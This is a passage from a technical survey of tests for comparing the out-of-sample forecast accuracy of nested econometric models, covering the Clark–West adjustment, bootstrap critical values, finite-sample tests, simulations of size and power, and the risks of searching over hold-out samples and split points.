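The ENC statistics test whether the benchmark forecast encompasses the larger model's forecast, meaning that mixing in some of the larger model's forecast can't reduce the loss. In a mixture with weight α on the larger model and 1 − α on the benchmark, the mean squared error is lowest when α equals the average of c divided by the average of (e₁ − e₂)². The average of c, and therefore the best weight, is zero apart from sampling noise if the extra predictors are useless, and positive if they help. A larger model can improve a mixture even when it forecasts worse than the benchmark on its own, which is why the ENC statistics often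 detect weak predictors that the MSE statistics miss.

All four tests are one-sided because, with known coefficients, the extra predictors can only improve the forecasts or leave them unchanged. Only large positive values of the test statistics are therefore evidence against the benchmark.

The correct cut-offs depend on k, on P/R and on the estimation scheme. McCracken's tables show how much they can vary. With 20 useless predictors and P/R = 50, the 95th percentile of MSE-F is −64 under an expanding window and −541 under a fixed scheme. In such a design, a tie between the larger model and its benchmark is overwhelming evidence that the extra predictors matter. McCracken concludes that the usual advice to prefer the simpler of two models that fit equally well doesn't carry over to out-of-sample scores.

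He also found that MSE-F usually detected weak predictors better than MSE-t when k and P/R were small, and worse when either was large. The expanding window generally gave the most power. His calculations cover one artificial case, with uncorrelated predictors of equal importance, so they are only a rough guide.

### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West offer a way to avoid special tables. They start from the identity given earlier, in which the squared gap between the two forecasts tilts the comparison towards the benchmark, and they add that squared gap back. For each forecast date, compute

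f = e₁² − [e₂² − gap²],

average f over the P forecasts and divide by its standard error. In practice a researcher can regress f on a constant and read off the t-statistic. Here too the standard error has to allow for any overlap.

Algebraically, f equals 2c, so the Clark–West statistic equals ENC-t. The adjustment therefore turns a comparison of losses into a test of encompassing.

Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error over 100 forecasts is 1.00 and the larger model's is 1.02. The relative loss is 1.02, and the benchmark wins. Suppose also that the average squared gap between the forecasts is 0.06 and the standard error of the average of f is 0.02. The adjusted difference is

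1.00 − (1.02 − 0.06) = 0.04,

and the t-statistic is 0.04/0.02 = 2. This is above the one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.645, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the extra predictors are useless.

Both results are correct because the relative loss of 1.02 describes forecasts made with noisy coefficients, while the t-statistic of 2 concerns the true coefficients. In the theory of estimation noise, the benchmark's expected loss is the noise variance plus the signal it misses. The larger model's expected loss is the noise variance plus its own estimation error, and the average squared gap between the two models' forecasts is the signal plus the estimation error. Solving these three equations gives a noise variance of 0.98, a missed signal of 0.02 and an estimation error of 0.04. The predictors carry real information, but estimating their coefficients added twice as much to the loss as that information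 removed. With about twice as much training data, the two models would have equal expected loss, and with more than that the larger model's would be lower.

Even in this comparison, a forecaster could have gained from the larger model by combining its forecast with the benchmark's. The best weight on the larger model's forecast is 0.02/0.06, or one third, which gives a mean squared error of 0.993. A simple average of the two forecasts gives 0.995. Both combinations beat the benchmark, although a forecaster would not have known the best weight in advance.

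Clark and West found the same pattern in real data. They forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for 1985 to 2004, with an initial training sample of 67 quarters. The benchmark used one lag of growth, and the larger model added four lags of an index of national economic activity. Under a rolling window, the larger model's mean squared error was 3.93, 1% above the benchmark's 3.89. The average squared gap between the two models' forecasts was about a quarter of the larger model's mean squared error, and the adjusted t-statistic was 2.07. Under an expanding window, the larger model's error was 3.67, below the benchmark's 3.80, and the adjusted t-statistic was again 2.07.

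Their second application gave weaker results. They used the dividend–price ratio to forecast monthly US stock returns from 1964 to 2004, against a benchmark with only a constant. The larger model did 3.4% worse with a rolling window (adjusted t-statistic 0.04) and 1.2% worse with an expanding one (1.17). The 1.17 is below the normal 10% cut-off of 1.282 but above the cut-off in the tables made for this statistic, so whether the result is significant at 10% depends on which cut-off the researcher uses.

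That discrepancy arises because the Clark–West statistic is only approximately normal. It is exactly normal in large samples if the benchmark has no estimated coefficients (for example, a forecast of no change) and the larger model uses a rolling window. For other cases, Clark and West checked 400 tabulated distributions, with up to 20 extra predictors and P/R from 0.1 to 20. In nearly all of them, a cut-off of 1.282 gives a true error rate between 5% and 10%, and 1.645 gives one between 1% and 5%. They acknowledge that they have no proof. Unless k = 1, the tables also assume one-step forecasts and constant noise variance, so a borderline result with several predictors and a long horizon deserves more caution.

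### How often a useless predictor wins

The distribution of MSE-F looks forbidding in the early literature, where it appears as a set of integrals over random paths. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015), showed that it has a simple form under an expanding window. A Wald statistic measures how strongly a sample contradicts the hypothesis that some coefficients are zero. For one coefficient and constant noise variance, it is the square of the ordinary t-statistic. With one extra coefficient and one-step forecasts,

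MSE-F ≈ W(T) − W(R) + ln(R/T),

where W(T) is the Wald statistic from the full sample and W(R) the one from the initial training sample. The last term is negative and equals the expected penalty. With k extra coefficients it becomes k·ln(R/T).

A researcher could therefore predict the result of the comparison, at least roughly, from two ordinary regressions. Suppose T = 200, R = 100 and the extra predictor has a t-statistic of 2 in the full sample. If its t-statistic in the first 100 quarters was 1.5, MSE-F is about 4 − 2.25 − 0.69 = 1.06, and the relative loss is about 0.99. If its t-statistic in the first 100 quarters was 2, MSE-F is about −0.69 and the larger model forecasts worse. For the larger model to forecast better, the squared t-statistic has to rise after the split point by more than the penalty, which is 0.69 here. In simulations with T = 200, the correlation between the actual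 statistic and the Wald formula was between 0.93 and 0.98 across six designs and ten split points.

If the predictor is useless, the two Wald statistics are correlated, because they share the first R observations. Hansen and Timmermann prove that the formula then has the same distribution as

√(1 − R/T) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln(R/T),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The larger model has the lower loss whenever this expression is positive, that is, when Z₁² − Z₂² exceeds ln(T/R)/√(1 − R/T). At R/T = 0.5 the threshold is 0.98, and the difference of squares exceeds it 20.8% of the time.

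The next table gives the probability that a larger model with k useless predictors has a relative loss below 1. The last column gives the relative loss below which the MSE-F test rejects the population hypothesis at the 5% level, for T = 200 and k = 4.

| R/T | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | 5% cut-off for the relative loss, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.017 |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% | 0.982 |
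| 0.9 | 34.5% | 35.8% | 34.2% | 0.924 |

A useless predictor beats the benchmark less than half the time because the penalty always counts against it, but a late split point brings its win rate much closer to half. If a researcher trains on the first 90% of the data and reports a relative loss of 0.99, the result is weak evidence that the predictor helps, because a useless one beats the benchmark in about a third of such comparisons. If the researcher starts forecasting after 10% of the data, four useless predictors would beat the benchmark in only about one in 75 comparisons.

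With these cut-offs, R = 20 and four extra predictors, the test can reject the population hypothesis even when the larger model's mean squared error is up to 1.7% above the benchmark's, because four useless predictors would on average have raised it by 5.1%. With R = 180, the larger model's error must be at least 7.6% below the benchmark's for the test to reject. These figures rest on large-sample theory and constant noise variance, and they are rough when the first regression has only 20 observations.

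The formula also shows that the Stata example contains weak evidence that unemployment helps, though stronger than the ordinary t-test suggests. The t-statistic was only a third, which looks like no evidence when compared with a normal distribution. But two useless predictors would produce an MSE-F of 1.0 or more only about one time in ten, again assuming constant noise variance and an expanding window.

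Hansen and Timmermann use their result to criticize out-of-sample tests of whether the extra coefficients are zero. The out-of-sample statistic subtracts the evidence in the first R observations from the full-sample evidence against the benchmark, which weakens the test. They argue that the ordinary full-sample Wald test is more powerful for this question and easier to adapt to changing noise variance. They see a better case for out-of-sample comparisons when the question is how much estimation error hurts actual forecasts.

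### Critical values from simulated data

When k is above 1 and the forecasts overlap or the noise variance changes with the predictors, the distributions of all four statistics depend on features of the data that no table can cover. Researchers then turn to a bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets in which the hypothesis is true and recomputes the statistic on each. Clark and McCracken give the steps of their fixed-regressor bootstrap. For one-step forecasts they are:

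1. Estimate the benchmark on the whole sample and keep its fitted values. Estimate the larger model on the whole sample and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a separate random draw from a standard normal distribution, and add the result to the benchmark's fitted value for that date. This gives an artificial target series that the extra predictors don't help to forecast.
3. Repeat the entire comparison on the artificial series, with the original predictors, the same split point and the same re-estimation scheme. Record the statistic.
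4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the 5% cut-off.

Step 2 keeps the size of each residual at its original date, so a volatile year in the data remains volatile in the artificial series. For longer horizons, the researcher first fits a moving-average model to the residuals and uses it to build the artificial errors, so that they overlap as the real ones do. Clark and McCracken proved that this method is valid in large samples for the population hypothesis.

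An older version also generates the predictors. It fits equations for the target and each predictor, leaving the extra predictors out of the target's equation, then uses these equations and randomly drawn residuals to build new series one period at a time. It has worked well in simulations, but when Clark and McCracken wrote their survey, nobody had proved it valid for forecasts more than one step ahead. The fixed-regressor method is also slightly easier to program. Both are slower than the Clark–West test because they repeat all the re-estimation for every artificial dataset.

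### Should a forecaster use the larger model now?

None of the tests so far answers the central bank's question. In large samples, a test of the population hypothesis will reject the benchmark whenever the extra coefficients are non-zero, however small, but a forecaster with 80 observations may still forecast more accurately with the benchmark.

Large-sample theory normally lets the training sample grow without limit. Estimation noise then disappears and the larger model wins whenever its predictors have any value, which makes it hard to test equal accuracy in the finite sample. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) instead holds the rolling window at a fixed length and lets only the number of forecasts grow. Estimation noise then remains, so the loss differences keep a positive variance even for nested models, and the ordinary t-statistic has a normal distribution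 in the limit. The test allows misspecified models and works with almost any estimation method. It can also be two-sided, since the benchmark may be the better forecaster in the finite sample.

The method doesn't cover the expanding window, because estimation noise fades as the training sample grows. It also requires a window that is short relative to the number of forecasts, so it isn't obvious that the theory applies with a window of R = 80 and P = 120 forecasts.

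McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which the statistic grows without bound even though the hypothesis is true. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that the test is not valid under a fixed scheme. If the forecaster estimates the coefficients only once, the same estimation error enters every forecast, and the average loss difference converges to a value that depends on those coefficients. That value is almost never exactly zero, even if it would average zero over many possible training samples, so adding forecasts makes the test more likely to reject a true hypothesis.

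Giacomini and White also proposed a stronger, conditional hypothesis: given what the forecaster knows at each date, the two models have the same expected loss. They wanted to let forecasters ask whether one model does better in, say, recessions. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this hypothesis can't hold for estimated models except in very special cases. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two forecasts and y the outcome. The difference in squared errors is

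(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

The forecaster already knows f₁ and f₂, so if they differ, the expected value of this expression is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Both forecasts contain estimation errors that depend on the forecaster's choice of window, so the hypothesis is true only if expected inflation moves with those errors at every date. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, takes the slightly milder view that the hypothesis can hold but is very unlikely to, and that the tests typically have low power.

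The objection is strong against the conditional hypothesis. The unconditional hypothesis, that the models are equally accurate on average, can still hold, but testing it requires a corrected standard error. In Zhu and Timmermann's example, the benchmark forecasts zero and the larger model forecasts the mean of the last m observations. The noise variance is 1 and the true mean is 1/√m, so the benchmark's omission of the mean and the larger model's estimation noise each add 1/m to the expected squared error, and the models are equally accurate on average. Giacomini and White's conditional hypothesis implies uncorrelated loss differences, so their simplest statistic ignores correlation. But consecutive windows share m − 1 of their m observations, which makes the loss differences correlated. The statistic should have a variance of 1. With normal noise and m = 10, its variance is 0.57, so the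 test rejects too rarely. With strongly skewed noise, the variance can exceed 3, and the test rejects far too often.

A standard error that allows for correlation solves this in principle. In practice the correlation lasts for at least m periods, and 120 forecasts are too few to estimate 80 autocorrelations reliably. Zhu and Timmermann suggest dividing the loss differences into K consecutive blocks, averaging each block and applying an ordinary t-test to the K averages. This works for any loss function if the loss differences are stationary, but the test loses power. With two blocks, as in their simulations, the two-sided 5% cut-off is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so only a very consistent advantage will be significant.

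Clark and McCracken took another approach, which also works with an expanding window. They let the extra coefficients shrink as the training sample grows, at the same rate as the estimation error. This assumption is unrealistic, but it preserves the trade-off between signal and noise in large samples, so the theory can describe a benchmark and a larger model that are equally accurate.

Their test modifies the bootstrap so that the extra predictors carry a signal of exactly the break-even size in the artificial data. The researcher estimates the larger model on the full sample, constraining the combined size of the extra coefficients to produce that signal. The fitted values from this regression replace the benchmark's fitted values in step 1 above, and the remaining steps are the same. The test rejects if the larger model's advantage is greater than would usually arise between models that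 are equally accurate on average.

Rejecting equal accuracy in the finite sample requires a much lower relative loss than rejecting it in population. Hansen and Timmermann extend their formula to small non-zero coefficients, so the two thresholds can be compared. With T = 200, R = 80 and one extra predictor, the MSE-F test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy in population if the relative loss is below about 0.987, and in the finite sample if it is below about 0.96. A relative loss of 0.975 would therefore be good evidence that the predictor has some value, but poor evidence that a forecaster should use it.

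Clark and McCracken prove that their bootstrap is valid at any forecast horizon when the larger model adds one predictor. When it adds several, their proof requires one-step-ahead forecasts and constant noise variance. The first result covers many published comparisons, which add one lag of one variable to a benchmark. The method also needs an estimate of the noise term, which becomes imprecise at long horizons.

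### Restoring the normal distribution

Several recent papers return to the population hypothesis and aim for test statistics whose large-sample distribution is exactly normal, so that no special tables or bootstrap are needed. All of them have to keep the variance of the loss difference from going to zero.

*A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) does this by scoring the two models over slightly different periods. The larger model's average might cover all P forecasts and the benchmark's only the first 90%. The errors at the shared dates still nearly cancel, but the unshared dates leave some ordinary random variation, which makes the statistic normally distributed. The method works with expanding windows, noise variance that changes over time, and very persistent predictors.

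The added variation makes small differences in accuracy harder to detect. With 120 forecasts and normal errors, scoring the benchmark on the first 108 and the larger model on all 120 gives the loss difference a standard error of 4.3% of the noise variance. On matched dates, the difference that one useless predictor produces has a standard deviation of only 1.3% when R/T is 0.4. Mismatched dates also break the usual rule of scoring both models on the same quarters, and an unusual final year would affect only one of the averages. Pitarakis proposes averaging over many segment lengths and an adjustment that raises power, and reports that the tests then do well in simulations.

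*Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) uses all the forecasts. Under the encompassing hypothesis, the average of e₁² equals the average of e₁·e₂. Pitarakis estimates the first with an ordinary mean. For the second, he splits the forecasts into two unequal parts and averages the means of the two parts. If the split falls 40% of the way through, this estimate has a variance about 4% higher than the ordinary mean's, and the small difference in how the two estimates weight the forecasts is enough to keep the statistic from degenerating. Unlike the earlier method, the test covers forecasts several steps ahead under an expanding window.

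*Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) extends both ideas to predictors that the researcher must first estimate, such as a common factor extracted from many economic series.

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, address a more general case, in which two models may share some predictors without one containing the other, and a researcher usually doesn't know in advance whether the variance of the loss differences will collapse. They add random noise to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the sample grows. If the variance doesn't collapse, the noise becomes negligible. If it does, the noise dominates, and because the noise is normal, so is the statistic. The error rate is correct in large samples for nested, overlapping and non-nested models,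 so the researcher can skip a preliminary test of which case applies. One drawback is that two researchers with the same data can get different answers, because each draws different random numbers.

These newer tests make the population question easier to answer, but they don't help a forecaster decide whether to use the larger model with the data available. The table lists the tests for each question.

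| Test | Hypothesis | Estimation scheme | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano and West, standard form | Equal accuracy in population, for non-nested models only | Expanding, rolling or fixed | Normal |
| MSE-F and MSE-t | Equal accuracy in population | Expanding, rolling or fixed, each with its own values | Tables or bootstrap |
| ENC-F | Equal accuracy in population | Expanding or rolling | Tables or bootstrap |
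| Clark and West (the same as ENC-t) | Equal accuracy in population | Expanding or rolling | Approximately normal, or bootstrap |
| Pitarakis, different scoring periods | Equal accuracy in population | Expanding | Normal |
| Pitarakis, split averages | Equal accuracy in population | Expanding, including several steps ahead | Normal |
| Corradi and colleagues | Equal accuracy in population, for nested or non-nested models | Expanding, with extensions to rolling and fixed | Normal |
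| Giacomini and White, unconditional | Equal accuracy in the finite sample | Rolling, with a short window | Normal, if the standard error allows for correlation |
| Zhu and Timmermann, block t-test | Equal accuracy in the finite sample | Rolling | Student t with K − 1 degrees of freedom |
| Clark and McCracken, break-even bootstrap | Equal accuracy in the finite sample | Expanding or rolling | Bootstrap |

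## Simulation: how often the tests err, and whether a hold-out sample helps at all

The cut-offs in the last section rest on large-sample theory, but most forecasters have a few hundred observations at best. Researchers use simulations to measure how often the tests err in samples of that size, because they can't count errors in real data without knowing the true equation. They generate an artificial dataset from a known equation for the target, with random shocks, then run the whole forecast comparison and record whether the test rejects the benchmark. Repeating this several thousand times gives a rejection rate. Rejections are false findings if the extra predictors have no effect in the equation, and failures to reject are missed findings if they do.

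A test's size is its rate of false findings, and its power is the rate at which it detects real effects. A test at the 10% level should have a size of 10%. A much lower size is also a defect, because a test that rarely rejects misses more real effects.

### False findings one step ahead

Clark and West ran 48 sets of one-step forecast simulations, with 5,000 artificial datasets in each. Some imitate monthly stock returns, with a slow-moving predictor modelled on the dividend–price ratio. Others imitate quarterly GDP growth, with four lags of an index of economic activity as the extra predictors. R runs from 80 to 240 and P from 40 to 720. In the table, the raw test is the ordinary t-test on the difference in squared errors, and the adjusted test is the Clark–West test.

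| Test and cut-off | Median size at the 10% level | Median size at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, normal cut-off | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adjusted, normal cut-off | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Adjusted, bootstrap cut-off | 9.6% | 4.8% |

At the 10% level, the adjusted test's size was between 5% and 10% in all 48 sets, as the tabulated distributions had suggested. The bootstrap did slightly better, but Clark and West based it on the correct form of the equations that generated the data, which a forecaster would not know.

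The raw test gets worse as the evaluation sample grows. In the stock-return design with a rolling window of 120 months, it rejects in 1.8% of datasets with 120 forecasts and in almost none with 720, because more forecasts give a more precise estimate of the larger model's handicap. With 720 forecasts, the useless predictor raises the mean squared error by 0.24 on average, while the k/n rule gives only 0.15 (the noise variance of 18 divided by 120). The difference probably comes from the predictor's persistence, since a slow-moving predictor is often far from its window average on the forecast date, which magnifies the effect of any error in its coefficient. The rule therefore understates the penalty for persistent predictors such as valuation ratios and interest rates.

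Clark and West then gave the predictors real effects. In the stock-return design with R = 120, P = 360 and an expanding window, the adjusted test at the 10% level detected the predictor in 19% of datasets with the normal cut-off and 27% with the bootstrap. The raw test detected it in 3% with the normal cut-off and 24% with the bootstrap, so most of the raw test's weakness comes from using the normal cut-off.

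Even the best of these rates is low because the predictor is weak. Clark and West put its contribution at about 5% of the mean squared error, but the coefficients they list imply 0.17%, and a 5% signal would make detection almost certain. The two models would break even in this design at a signal of about 0.39%, so the larger model should lose on average even though it is the true one. The predictors in the GDP design are much stronger, and with only R = 80 and P = 40 the adjusted test detects them in 97% of datasets and the raw test in 58%.

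### False findings a year ahead

At longer horizons the adjusted test errs in the other direction and rejects too often. Clark and West repeated the GDP design for forecasts four quarters ahead. With R = 120 and P = 40, the adjusted test at the 10% level rejected a true benchmark in 15% of datasets. In the monthly design, with forecasts twelve months ahead and R = P = 120, the rate was 18% to 19%.

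With only 37 overlapping forecasts, even a standard error that allows for the overlap tends to be too small. With P = 160 the rejection rate fell back to 9%. The raw test rejected in only 7% of datasets at P = 40, which is close to the correct rate, but probably because two errors offset each other. The estimation penalty pushes the statistic down, and the small standard error pushes it away from zero.

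The bootstrap kept the adjusted test's size at 10% to 11% in these short samples. It reproduces the overlap in every artificial dataset, so its cut-offs allow for the faulty standard error. A better standard error also helps. Clark and McCracken compared several in simulations and found that a careful choice makes tests of multi-step forecasts more accurate. One well-known correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the t-statistic by

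√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n],

where n is the number of forecasts and h the horizon. For 37 forecasts four quarters ahead the factor is 0.91. If the statistic is roughly normal, shrinking it this much would lower a false rejection rate of 15% only to about 13%. A forecaster with a short evaluation sample should therefore use the bootstrap as well.

### Does splitting the sample waste data?

A predictor that is significant in a full-sample regression often fails to beat the benchmark out of sample. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue that the out-of-sample test may have missed a real effect, although many researchers conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Adding useless predictors always improves the in-sample fit, but it doesn't make the in-sample F-test unreliable, because the test accounts for the number of predictors. With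 correct critical values, both tests have the right size in large samples, so the choice between them depends on power.

Inoue and Kilian calculated large-sample power for one predictor, with split points from 30% to 70% of the sample. The in-sample tests had more power than the out-of-sample tests at every split and signal strength. We can estimate the loss in power with the Wald formula from the previous section. Suppose a predictor is strong enough that a two-sided t-test at the 5% level would detect it in 80% of full samples. If half the sample is used for initial training, the MSE-F test at the same level detects it in about 63%. A one-sided t-test on the full sample, which a researcher can use when theory fixes the sign of the coefficient, detects it in about 88%.

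Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, applied this kind of reasoning to stock returns by simulating a world in which they are predictable and all movements in the dividend yield come from changes in expected returns. The simulated series are modelled on annual US data for 1927 to 2004. Forecasts start after 20 years, and the benchmark forecast is the average return up to that point.

The dividend yield beat the benchmark in only about 20% of the simulated samples. In 32% of them it did worse than in the real data, and that share rose to 39% when the yield was more persistent. By the simple break-even formula, the larger model should have been ahead, since the signal was nearly 5% of the noise variance, above the break-even value of about 2.3%. Cochrane attributes the poor scores to the yield's persistence and the short samples, which fits the extra penalty in Clark and West's stock-return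 design.

A bad score is weak evidence against predictability only if it is also common when returns are predictable. With this split, large-sample theory implies that a useless predictor would beat the benchmark in about 14% of samples, while Cochrane's real predictor did so in about 20%. The 14% is rough because the theory ignores persistence, but the sign of the score clearly does little to distinguish predictable returns from unpredictable ones.

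Cochrane concludes that returns may be predictable even though dividend-yield regressions are unlikely to help an investor forecast in real time. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* also argues that a predictor with a poor out-of-sample score may still be useful, and proposes measuring the investment performance it produces instead. In the paper's simulations, this measure averages zero when returns are unpredictable and above zero when they are predictable.

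### The reply: a test of stability

Cochrane's simulations assume a relationship that never changes, as do most power calculations. Welch and Goyal object to that assumption. They use the out-of-sample comparison to check whether the relationship is stable in models that already look significant in sample. On this view, the relevant power is the out-of-sample test's detection rate among simulated datasets in which the in-sample test is also significant.

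For the book-to-market ratio, the out-of-sample test detected a stable relationship in 42% of all simulated datasets and in 67% of those with a significant in-sample result. For three other predictors, the rates were 47% to 72% across all datasets and 77% to 85% among those with a significant in-sample result. The increase is partly because the two tests share data, so a dataset in which chance favors the predictor tends to do well on both. Even at 67%, one in three stable, significant models would fail the out-of-sample test, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model is unstable.

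Welch and Goyal also report that none of their simulations did as badly as book-to-market did in the real data. That is hard to believe, because the real shortfall in root mean squared error was only 0.01 percentage points a year, and 22% of the simulations had a score of zero or below.

Welch and Goyal's argument from timing is better. A stable model whose only problem is estimation noise should forecast poorly at first and then improve, but their models did the opposite. A relationship that weakened or disappeared would explain that pattern, while low power would not. They add that a standard stability test, CUSUMQ, rejected stability for all their monthly models and most of their annual ones. But CUSUMQ tracks squared regression errors, so it also responds to changes in volatility, and US stock returns were much more volatile in the 1930s than later.

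Inoue and Kilian, by contrast, consider the in-sample F-test more robust to structural change than an out-of-sample test. If a predictor works in only part of the sample, the F-test will still detect it in a large enough sample, while an out-of-sample test may miss it. In the published version, which has the same title, Inoue and Kilian (2005) also argue that unmodelled structural change does not plausibly explain why in-sample tests reject more often.

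That is an advantage if the question is whether the predictor ever mattered. But an investor or a central bank wants to know whether it matters now, and a full-sample test can be significant because of a relationship that ended decades ago. The dispute is therefore mostly about which question to ask. For a stable relationship the in-sample test is better, and the pattern of out-of-sample errors over time is useful mainly for checking whether the relationship is stable.

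### Does a hold-out sample prevent overfitting?

The other common defense of out-of-sample comparisons is that they catch models that a researcher found by searching. Clark (2000), in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, simulated such a search. The target variable depended only on its own previous value. The search started with up to 20 useless predictors in the regression and dropped the least significant one at a time until only significant ones remained.

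At a 10% significance level, the search kept at least one useless predictor in nearly 70% of datasets with 10 candidates and in about 90% with 20. Clark then compared forecasts from the chosen model with forecasts from the true one. In one version, the search used only the first 100 observations, and Clark used the last 20 for scoring. In the other, the search used all 120, and Clark then re-estimated the chosen model on the first 100 to produce "out-of-sample" forecasts. The table shows how often the useless predictors that the search kept passed each test.

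| Test | Search on the first 100 observations | Search on all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE-t | 4.6% | 22.4% |
| ENC-t | 8.1% | 30.3% |
| MSE-F | 11.9% | 40.6% |
| ENC-F | 20.2% | 50.6% |

A spurious model passes both stages in roughly 3% to 14% of all datasets, depending on the test, when the search excludes the scored data, and in about 16% to 35% when it uses the full sample. Clark notes that many researchers choose their model on all the data and then generate forecasts for past periods. The hold-out sample then gives little protection, even though every coefficient is estimated only from past data.

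A true hold-out sample reduces power. When Clark gave one of 10 candidates a real effect, the search found exactly the right model in only 26% of datasets. In those datasets, the tests on 20 forecasts confirmed the predictor between 21% and 61% of the time. ENC-t confirmed it 35% of the time with 20 forecasts and 79% with 100. When the total sample is fixed, a longer hold-out period raises the power of the final test but leaves less data for the search, and Clark found no split that was generally best.

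A researcher who knows how many candidates the search covered can also correct the in-sample test. Michael Lovell suggested dividing the significance level by the number of candidates, so that with 10 candidates and an overall level of 5%, each predictor must be significant at 0.5%. In Clark's simulations this rule eliminated the overfitting without holding back any data. It doesn't help if the candidates come from decades of other people's searches, because nobody has counted those.

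Inoue and Kilian point out that the hold-out sample can become part of the search for a model, because a researcher who has seen the score from one comparison can try another predictor. How much this distorts the results depends on the cut-off for declaring a winner. Hansen and Timmermann measured the effect by simulation in a 2015 *Comment* on the Diebold–Mariano test. They generated 50 observations of pure noise, fitted every possible model with four predictors from a pool of candidates, and kept the best result. They counted a model as a winner if it reduced the total squared error by at least 9.49 times the noise variance, or about 19%.

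A single useless model with four predictors achieves that in sample 5% of the time. Out of sample, on a separate set of 50 observations, a search had to cover all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 predictors to reach the same 5%. On average, four useless predictors reduce the in-sample squared error by four times the noise variance and raise the out-of-sample error by the same amount, so the search has a much larger gap to overcome out of sample.

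This protection comes entirely from the estimation penalty. Hansen and Timmermann warn that it is much weaker if the researcher compensates the larger model for its complexity, as the Clark–West adjustment does. That adjustment helps the test find weak predictors, but it also makes the test easier to pass by searching. They also warn that trying many split points can more than quadruple a 5% rejection rate. They recommend publishing in-sample and out-of-sample results together, because a good out-of-sample score is more likely to be spurious if the in-sample fit is poor.

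### How many forecasts are enough?

A comparison can also miss a real difference because it scores too few forecasts. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how large an improvement must be to be significant at the 5% level. He simulated a million pairs of forecast-error series with equal variances and recorded the ratio of sample variances that was exceeded in 5% of the pairs. The table converts his ratios into relative losses. The figures are for normal errors that are uncorrelated over time, and each column is for a different correlation between the two models' errors.

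| Number of forecasts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 160 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, the better model's loss has to be 29% lower to count as significant. Ashley concludes that a useful comparison needs at least 40 to 80 forecasts and that detecting a 20% improvement typically takes more than 100. His percentages are slightly misleading because he calls a ratio of 1.45 a 45% reduction, when the smaller variance is 31% below the larger. His 20% improvement is likewise a 17% reduction.

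Errors that persist over time, as in multi-step forecasts, usually make the requirement stricter. With 80 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' errors, strong persistence in both error series lowers the required relative loss from 0.85 to 0.63. Fat-tailed errors make a large difference when the two models' errors are unrelated, but hardly any when the correlation is 0.9.

Ashley also gives an example of how a short comparison can mislead. Two models of US wheat consumption differed by 19% in mean squared error over 16 quarters, and his bootstrap test found the difference significant at the 5% level. Both models made one very large error, in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the difference was 15% and no longer significant at that level.

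Nested models usually make much more similar errors than those in the table, so smaller improvements are detectable. In the Stata inflation comparison, the standard error of the difference implies a correlation of about 0.98. With 55 forecasts, the larger model would have needed to reduce the loss by about 9% to pass the ordinary one-sided t-test, but the reduction was 1.8%. If that gain and the variability of the errors stayed the same, the test would need about 1,300 quarterly forecasts, or more than 300 years of data. The MSE-F test needs far less data to show that the extra coefficients are not zero, but quarterly data will rarely provide direct evidence that the larger model's average loss is lower if the gain is only 1% or 2%.

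## Re-running one comparison with many split points and windows

A researcher can find out how much a result depends on R by repeating the comparison for every R with the same data and models. With an expanding window, the forecast for a given quarter uses all earlier data wherever the split point falls, so moving the split only adds or drops forecasts at the start of the evaluation sample. With a rolling window, R is also the length of every training sample, so a new R changes each forecast as well as the number of forecasts.

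### The best of many split points

Hansen and Timmermann considered a researcher who runs the MSE-F test at every split point between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the most favorable result. They simulated 10,000 samples in which the extra predictors were useless, and estimated the models on an expanding window. The second and third columns of the table show how often a test at the stated level rejects the benchmark at one or more split points.

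| Extra predictors | 5% test rejects at some split | 1% test rejects at some split | Smallest p-value needed for a true 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |

When the larger model adds one useless predictor, searching over split points raises the false rejection rate of a 5% test to 15%. Even a search limited to split points between 80% and 90% of the sample raises it above 10%.

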